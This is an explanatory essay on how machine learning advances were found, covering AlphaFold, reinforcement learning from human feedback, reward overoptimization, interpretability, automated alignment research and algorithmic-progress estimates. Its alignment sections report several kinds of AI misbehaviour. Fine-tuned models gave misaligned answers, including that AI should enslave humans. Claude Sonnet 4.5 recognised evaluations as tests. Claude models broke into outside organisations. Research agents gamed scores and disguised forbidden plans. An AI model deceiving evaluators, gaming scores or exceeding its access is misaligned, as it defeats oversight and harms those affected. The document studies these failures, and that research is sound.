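Masters and colleagues tested whether four models' predictions follow the physics of binding. The protein CDK2 binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, partly because positively charged residues hold ATP's negative charges. They replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the positive charges. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all still put ATP in the same place. When they filled the site with bulky residues instead, two of the four models left ATP entirely inside it, in some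 cases with atoms overlapping. Across 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the original position in more than half of the cases that it had first predicted correctly, whichever type of change they made.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, did something similar to whole proteins. They mutated 200 proteins in ways meant to be as disruptive as possible. With 40 percent of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold on average for proteins with a single chain. It also did so for 15 proteins known to switch shape, even when the mutations hit the regions responsible. ESMFold's predictions changed after far fewer mutations. Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so some may keep their shape, but that is very unlikely for most. The alignment might also have made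 up for the damaged sequence.

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, found that the early blocks of the ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 networks record chemical properties such as charge, and that the late blocks record distances. They then altered the internal numbers that represent charge so that two neighbouring helices appeared to carry opposite charges. In all three networks, this could turn the helices into a hairpin, two strands lying side by side, as the attraction between real opposite charges would favour. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in ESMFold pushed them about 10 ångströms apart. The team studied only short stretches of protein, and the networks' confidence in the altered shapes was low.

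These results do not really conflict. A network can respond to charge in the right direction and still give it too little weight when the rest of the sequence resembles a familiar protein. The training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins and include few mutations that wreck a protein, so training did little to teach the networks what such mutations do. AlphaFold has probably learned some physical regularities that hold for proteins similar to natural ones, which is much less than a theory of folding. This hardly matters to a biologist who wants the shape of an ordinary protein, but it matters a great deal to someone designing a new protein or asking whether a mutation causes disease.

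### Fields without such an archive

The Protein Data Bank covers only part of protein science. It has far more data on proteins' final shapes than on how they reach them, and few structures of damaged proteins. Feldman and colleagues recommend training on destabilised and misfolded proteins, and on several shapes per protein. Another approach is to calculate the missing data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a model that had to predict energies as well as structures, and reports that this was essential to its performance on other tasks.

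Most sciences have data less suited to machine learning. Weather forecasting is an exception, with decades of global measurements in consistent formats, and machine learning has done well there. Materials chemists seldom publish failed recipes, so a network cannot learn from them what to avoid. In medicine, laboratories measure drug effects in different ways, and the results vary between patients. Protein structures were unusually well suited to an archive because a protein usually has one shape that any competent laboratory can confirm. The effect of a drug has no such fixed answer, so money alone would not give medicine equally good data.

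### Where AlphaFold's success came from

The idea that a protein's sequence determines its shape came from Anfinsen, and the idea of inferring contacts between amino acids from related sequences came from evolutionary biology and statistical physics. Attention came from the transformer, which engineers had built for translation. DeepMind's contribution was to combine these in one network, settling the details by experiment.

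Long before AlphaFold worked, scientists could explain why a protein's structure can be predicted from its sequence, and why an alignment of related sequences contains the information needed to do so. They still cannot explain how the trained network predicts structures from alignments so accurately. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, calls the system "a product of engineering" whose inner workings have become a scientific problem.

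Data were scarce for decades, but in the end the scarce input was a good network design. Baker's group and the other entrants in 2020 could use the same Protein Data Bank, and several of them used the large sequence database that Jumper's team had released, yet their errors were about three times as large as AlphaFold's. Compute does not explain the gap either. The final training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, though this leaves out all the earlier experiments.

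Theory led to real predictions. Anfinsen's dogma implied that a protein's sequence contains enough information to determine its structure, and researchers used statistical methods to predict specific pairs of residues that experiments later showed to be in contact. But no one could work out from either how accurate a neural network would be. The team learned that from CASP, where they had to submit the network's predictions before the experimental structures were published.

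## How alignment methods have been found so far

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody checks. Researchers in the field rarely have known answers to test against, whereas AlphaFold's designers could check each prediction against an experimentally measured structure. Although the field began with arguments about systems that did not exist yet, most of its methods came from experiments and were not science-led. Researchers found one of the most discussed results by accident.

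### Learning from human comparisons

Programmers can train an agent to play Breakout because the game keeps score. Nobody can write a formula that scores answers to questions, or even backflips, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train agents for games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

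1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusted its predicted rewards to fit the choices people had made so far.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the rewards:

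probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If the reward model gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. If they keep choosing B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's. Chess ratings work much the same way.

Agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

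The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the team was no longer collecting comparisons that could correct it.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers for a separate dataset of about 33,000. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used proximal policy optimization to raise the reward model's scores for GPT-3's answers. They called the result InstructGPT.

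The contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. InstructGPT was no better on two tests of social bias and still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with almost the same method later that year.

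The training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang's team found by experiment that mixing in some ordinary text prediction greatly reduced this decline. They noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of the people who supplied the data, mostly contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

### How far to trust a reward model

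Raising the score from a reward model improves answers at first but eventually makes them worse, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the large model's scores.

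The simplest way to optimize is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true reward follows

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

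| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these values, choosing among about 148 answers works best, and choosing among 22,000 is worse than choosing among 16. For reinforcement learning, the formula uses β × ln d instead of β × d. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer.

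Gao's team found the formulas by trying different curves. But they settled on the formula for choosing among n answers with data only up to n = 1,000, and then tested it up to n = 60,000. This made it an advance prediction by extrapolation, like those from Hoffmann's scaling laws.

Existing theory had explained only part of the pattern. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. The true reward would therefore never fall as the score rose. It did fall, which Gao's team attributed mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

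Some plausible guesses failed too. A larger language model did not reach its peak any sooner than a smaller one. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not give better answers at a given distance, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also noted that their experiment leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

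*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) unexpectedly found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits newer methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

A derivation of part of the law came almost four years after the law itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. If training uses M comparisons and the KL divergence is K, the gain in quality is at most

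σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The square root of K is Gao's d, so this explains why reward at first rises in proportion to d. The second term is a ceiling set by the data. If p is 0.1, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6 and a million support about 12.2, so a hundred times more data raises the ceiling by only 27 percent.

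In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a model with 70 billion weights again stood in for people, and the results closely matched the predicted shape. They don't derive Gao's formula for the decline. They trace the square root to a 2016 analysis of selection bias, so a theorist could have predicted the early rise before Gao's team measured it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which hardly anyone had foreseen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further on a small, specialized dataset, using 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Some asserted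 that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

The 20 percent figure depends on the choice of questions. The rate was about 6 percent on a larger set that the team had chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model from Alibaba.

In the study's controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The change therefore depended not just on the code but also on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving the person it was supposed to help.

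Betley's team came across the effect while studying whether fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour. In a follow-up study, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the original result was published found it highly unexpected. Theories of reward hacking or deceptive AI had not identified training on insecure code as a likely cause of broad misalignment.

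Explanations and partial fixes followed within months:

- Turner and Soligo's team got the same effect from bad medical advice and other harmful data, in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. This made it much cheaper to study.
- Researchers at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model.
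- Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, even though it still cheated. The trick, known as inoculation prompting, resembles Betley's control with the computer security class.

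These studies explain well what changes inside a model and how to reverse it. They do not predict which new dataset will cause trouble, so developers still have to train a model on the data and test it.

### What interpretability has explained

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, then those for Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did.

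Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, including speech. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they asked whether language models also have a small set of internal states that the models can put into words and use for reasoning.

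Gurnee's team measured how a small change in a token's list of numbers at one layer would affect the words that the model writes then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. The average is a table J, which lets them translate an internal state into words:

word probabilities = softmax(W × rescaled(J × internal state))

where W is the table that the model itself uses to choose its next token. Averaging separates what a number generally means from what it happens to do in one text. If raising a number raises the score for "bug" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, its average effect is 3. If it raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 5 and 1 in the others, the average is 0.

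Using a method called the Jacobian lens, researchers found words in models' internal states that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They found "halfway" and "done" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

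Their most interesting test went from an explanation to a new training method more directly than most alignment results do. They predicted that if a model reasons with the same internal states it uses for words it might say, then training it to say certain things when interrupted should also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. So they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new internal states.

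The explanation covers only a small part of the model. The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and leaves out most of the model's internal features. Gurnee and colleagues also say that a transformer lacks several parts of the brain's supposed workspace, such as loops that send information back. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions.

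In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on narrower problems where it could measure success. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the project probably dead.

Part of the reason was sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few understandable features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved their scores for reproducing the internal state accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. It had also predicted that detectors built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

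*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used a case at Anthropic to argue that simple tools sometimes do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal states that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This showed that the tests had stopped working, and the team did not need a complete explanation of the model to find that out.

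One commenter objected to the change of plan, arguing that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful for, and that insisting on near-term uses discourages deep discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. So far, DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the second view, but it is only weak evidence against other ambitious approaches.

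Current tools can also miss serious problems. In 2026 Claude models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. After investigating, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe.

### Automated alignment research

Much of this work consists of proposing a fix, training a model and checking the result, which AI agents can now do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents tried to correct ten known failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's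 safety training).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Choose a method and write it up before seeing any result.
2. Submit the code to a monitoring program, which rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card.
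4. Receive a score from a separate program and share it with the other agents.

Chen's team scored each method on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on each. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't succeed by solving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. For example, closing 90, 90 and 0 percent of three gaps scored 0, while closing 50 percent of each scored 50.

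For all ten failures, the best method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a variant where the agents optimized a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

That comparison favors the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. The result shows that a cheap, fast search beats a single good guess, but it does not show that the agents are better researchers. They also relied heavily on known methods, and 98 percent of their proposals on sycophancy followed the same published approach.

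The fixes may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores for this ability fell with all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of the drops was large enough to fail the team's check, but the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A second monitoring program confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the team reported came from these cases, but the monitor may have missed others.

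Chen's team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The team did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also warn that the approach may not extend to problems where success is hard to measure.

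Related projects have had similar results. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. These projects all came from Anthropic or its fellows, so they aren't independent replications.

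### Where alignment knowledge came from

Learning from comparisons combined a formula from statistics with earlier work on training simple agents from people's rankings. Christiano's main contribution was to make it work with deep networks and very little human time. Worries about machines that pursue badly specified goals motivated the work but did not determine the method. Gurnee's team took their hypothesis from neuroscience, and Betley's team found emergent misalignment while looking for something else.

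Some correct explanations existed early. Bradley and Terry's formula explains how to infer rewards from choices, and Goodhart's law explains why optimizing against a reward model is risky. But nobody could explain why InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, when its training data contained very few of either.

In 2017 human attention was the scarce input, and the reward model reduced the amount needed by a factor of about a thousand. By 2026 Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run, but they lacked trustworthy tests. The team had to check every benchmark by hand before the agents could start, and the case of Sonnet 4.5 shows that a test can stop working even when the test hasn't changed.

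The best theoretical prediction was about training a model to reflect. An account of the model's internal states implied an effect, which the team then found. Gao's formula also predicted correctly, but by extending a measured curve. Goodhart's law correctly implied that optimizing against a reward model would eventually backfire, but not when. No theory predicted emergent misalignment, and the experts surveyed did not expect it either.

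## What the cases share and where they differ

Alignment methods are the last of the ten cases. The table lists the answers to the four questions for all ten, and two of its rows each combine a pair of methods.

| Case | Where did the idea come from? | When did a correct explanation exist? | Which input was scarce? | What did theory predict in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Earlier networks, improved by trial and error | Not yet | Data and compute | Nothing specific |
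| Support vector machines | Mathematics of the 1960s | Before, for why wide margins help | Understanding | An upper limit on error, usually far too high |
| Batch normalization and Adam | Earlier techniques | Afterwards, in part | Unclear | Faster training, for a reason that proved wrong |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | Calculus | Before | Software | Exact slopes and what they cost to compute |
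| The transformer | Earlier attention networks and a wish to use graphics cards fully | Before for its speed, not yet for its accuracy | A mix of skills | Faster training, but no translation score |
| Scaling laws | Measurement | Afterwards, in part | Compute and care | The shape of the curves, with the wrong steepness |
| Reinforcement learning | Animal psychology and the mathematics of planning | Afterwards for simple cases, not yet for large networks | Compute | New effects in animals, but not how well programs would play |
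| Diffusion models and hyperparameter transfer | Physics, and calculations about infinitely wide networks | Before, in part | Understanding | That small steps of noise are reversible, and how the best learning rate changes with width |
| AlphaFold | Biology, statistical physics and the transformer | Before for why sequences reveal shapes, not yet for the network | Data, then network design | Which parts of a protein touch, but not the network's accuracy |
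| Alignment methods | Statistics, earlier experiments, neuroscience and an accident | Before for a few parts, mostly afterwards | Human attention, then reliable tests | That optimizing a flawed reward backfires, but not when |

In all ten cases, nobody could calculate from theory how well the finished system would perform. The successful predictions were about narrower questions, such as how much computation the gradients would take or how the best learning rate would change with width. Hoffmann's team and OpenAI did forecast the loss of large models, but only by extending measured curves.

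Support vector machines, reverse-mode differentiation and diffusion models all began with theory, so the claim that engineering ran far ahead of science is wrong for those rows. Every deep learning system now uses reverse mode, while support vector machines gave way to networks that nobody could explain. The theory of reverse mode gives its users what they need to know, which is whether the slopes are right and how much computation they take. VC theory gives an upper limit on a classifier's error, when its users mostly wanted to know the error itself.

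Ideas that came from theory did not necessarily reach users sooner. Reverse mode, for example, took about forty years to reach most machine learning researchers. AlphaFold was neither clearly science-led nor clearly engineering-led, because biologists supplied the question, the data and the test, and engineers supplied the network.

Ten famous cases are also a biased sample, since most became famous because they worked. We can't tell from them how much the less famous changes contributed, so several researchers have tried to measure many innovations at once.

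### The 22,000-fold estimate

One measure of progress in algorithms is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If it needs half as much, that counts as a twofold gain. "Algorithms" here usually covers every improvement other than more compute, including better training data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and assumed that each weight and each training token becomes more valuable every year:

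effective weights = weights × e^(rate × years)

They used the same form for training tokens and fitted the rates to the data. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Their ten best versions, pooled, gave a slightly faster rate, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold when extended over 2014 to 2023. Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.

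Ho's team called the extrapolation naive and said they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time is also wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, those two values imply gains of 17 million-fold and about 190-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a deeper problem with the method, which compares the improvement per year with the improvement from using more data. If it underestimates the benefit of data, it overestimates algorithmic progress. This can happen when the groups with the most data have better or worse algorithms than everyone else at the time. Whitfill used experiments that held the algorithm fixed to make a first estimate that the published rate is about nine times too fast. That would shrink the 22,000-fold gain over the whole period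 to about threefold.

Other methods give rates closer to Ho's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold a year, depending on which models it includes. The interval for the 2.7-fold estimate runs from 1.1 to 6.5.

### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They began with ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time, such as the position encoding, the normalization or the optimizer. They then measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed that amount by less than a factor of 2.

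The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, predicted a total of 21.7. A network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The team then added estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested:

- 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token;
- 3 for better data;
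- 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens.

The product is about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000. It is still much larger than the threefold gain that Whitfill's correction implies, so that correction is probably too strong.

Gundlach's team suspected that some inventions help more as compute grows. To test this, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted each group's results to a power law:

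loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

C is the compute in FLOP and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. To match an older transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as about C^0.33 (the exponent is 0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1). This factor rises about tenfold with every thousandfold increase in C. By the fitted curves, it is about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range of the experiments, and about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget the team uses for 2023.

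They split this last figure between two changes. Using Hoffmann's formula, they calculated that following Kaplan's advice on model size would waste compute by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. The remaining factor of 352 is the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithm of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72 percent |
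| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16 percent |
| All changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12 percent |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100 percent |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. A hundredfold gain followed by a tenfold one makes a thousandfold gain, and the tenfold gain counts for a third of it. By this measure, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain the team could reconstruct. Their total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

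### How far to trust the reconstruction

The weakest step is the extrapolation. The 2023 budget is more than ten thousand times the compute of the largest experiments, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach's team anchored the curves at a measured point and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder version of the test gave a range from 17 to over 2 million. The version of the paper that the team presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave a total of 6,930 in its abstract, about twice the current figure.

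No one has worked out how to train very large LSTMs well. Developers needed years to learn how to scale transformers, and equally careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. Gundlach's team acknowledge this, and they also say they don't know how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. The factor of 3.7 therefore describes how much efficiency developers would have lost by following the rule, not how much they actually lost.

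Ho's team got a very different answer for the transformer, estimating its gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, even for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. Their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, so it could not show a steeper curve if there was one. But unlike Gundlach's team, they had data from large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the effect of scale might change with scale, so a difference in slope among small networks may not persist in larger ones.

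Neither team could separate better algorithms from better data. Patel and Han (2026) separated them in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, then training the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The first recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so these figures exclude the gain from switching to transformers, which dominates Gundlach's total. Patel and Han also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to absorb poor text.

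The total gain is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that a few changes account for most of it is more reliable. Gundlach's team found that their two main changes dominated however they varied the exponents. If they are right, the transformer matters far more than the many small adjustments to it, and better data is probably the next most important change. None of these came from a theory of learning. Better data also came from experiment, because people who assemble datasets usually filter the text and test the result.

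These measurements also miss contributions that every network in the comparison shares. Reverse-mode differentiation gets no credit, although nobody could train a large network without it. Gundlach's team note that some changes with small gains, such as better normalization, make training much more reliable. Patel and Han think that work on model designs was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Methods like muP, which keep the training of wide networks from diverging, are valuable for the same reason, so a measure of efficiency probably undervalues theory.

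Measured progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTMs fall further behind as compute rises. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero. Gundlach's team get both figures from the same models.

### Cheap experiments

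Barnett looked at how much compute innovations took to develop instead of what they contributed. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models, and added up the compute used in the original papers' experiments.

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation. Most such innovations are faster ways of doing the same calculation, and since the result is identical, nobody has to train a model to check it. Testing them can still require a lot of hardware for a short time, for example when a method divides work among many chips. Of the others, AdamW took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half as much as the transformer.

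Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under strict limits on compute. Half would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies were using in 2023.

These figures probably understate the compute that innovation required, because they exclude failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies did not publish. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips became cheaper, so costs rose. If that growth continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

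Researchers disagree about whether the most valuable ideas also take little compute to develop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argued that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale, and that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop. A critic on LessWrong replied that the three largest advances the article names all began as tiny experiments.

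The two changes in Gundlach's total took different amounts of compute to find. The Google team needed only one machine to find the transformer's advantage, but Hoffmann's team needed hundreds of training runs to correct Kaplan's mistake, which came from studying small models. Gundlach's team add that some ideas might make small networks worse and large ones better. Researchers who test only at small scale would discard such ideas, so a shortage of compute can lead them to miss a good idea even when the idea itself costs little.

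### From patronage to benchmarks

Trial and error on this scale needs a quick way to tell whether a change helped. Koch and Peterson trace the use of such tests to a shift in how the US government funded AI research. Their history draws on 45 interviews, archives and the publication records of 90,000 papers.

From the 1960s, the military research agency now called DARPA gave a few leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of two to three million dollars a year for the next three decades. Most of these researchers wanted to build intelligence from symbols and logical rules, but they disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to settle the question. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work and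 instead watched how confident the speakers seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

Progress fell far short of the promises, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s. Speech recognition had already lost most of its support. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would write a program to transcribe new recordings of speech, and the most accurate program would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's program used rules written by experts. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and which words the sounds probably represent. BBN won narrowly. Five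 more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won easily.

Other parts of AI adopted such contests, and a good score gradually became a requirement for publishing at the main conferences. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up control of their own agenda. They see this as a challenge to the belief, which Vannevar Bush helped spread, that science needs researchers who are free to follow their curiosity.

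### Who paid for neural networks?

An obvious objection is that contests select among ideas that others have already kept working on. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Convolutional networks had existed for decades before they won the ImageNet contest. A funder who looked only at benchmark scores would have had little reason to support deep neural networks while support vector machines were doing better.

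Public and charitable funders supported neural network research. The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. The Office of Naval Research and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, helped fund the work behind the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous. In 1987 Hinton moved to Toronto, partly because he disliked depending on military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that receives both government and private money, gave him a fellowship. In 2004, eight years before AlexNet, the institute started a programme on neural computation under his leadership, with LeCun and Bengio among its members.

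This is good evidence that patient funding helped the people who later succeeded, but it can't show that they would have stopped without it. Companies also funded researchers patiently, as Bell Labs did with LeCun, and Li built ImageNet without the federal grants she had applied for.

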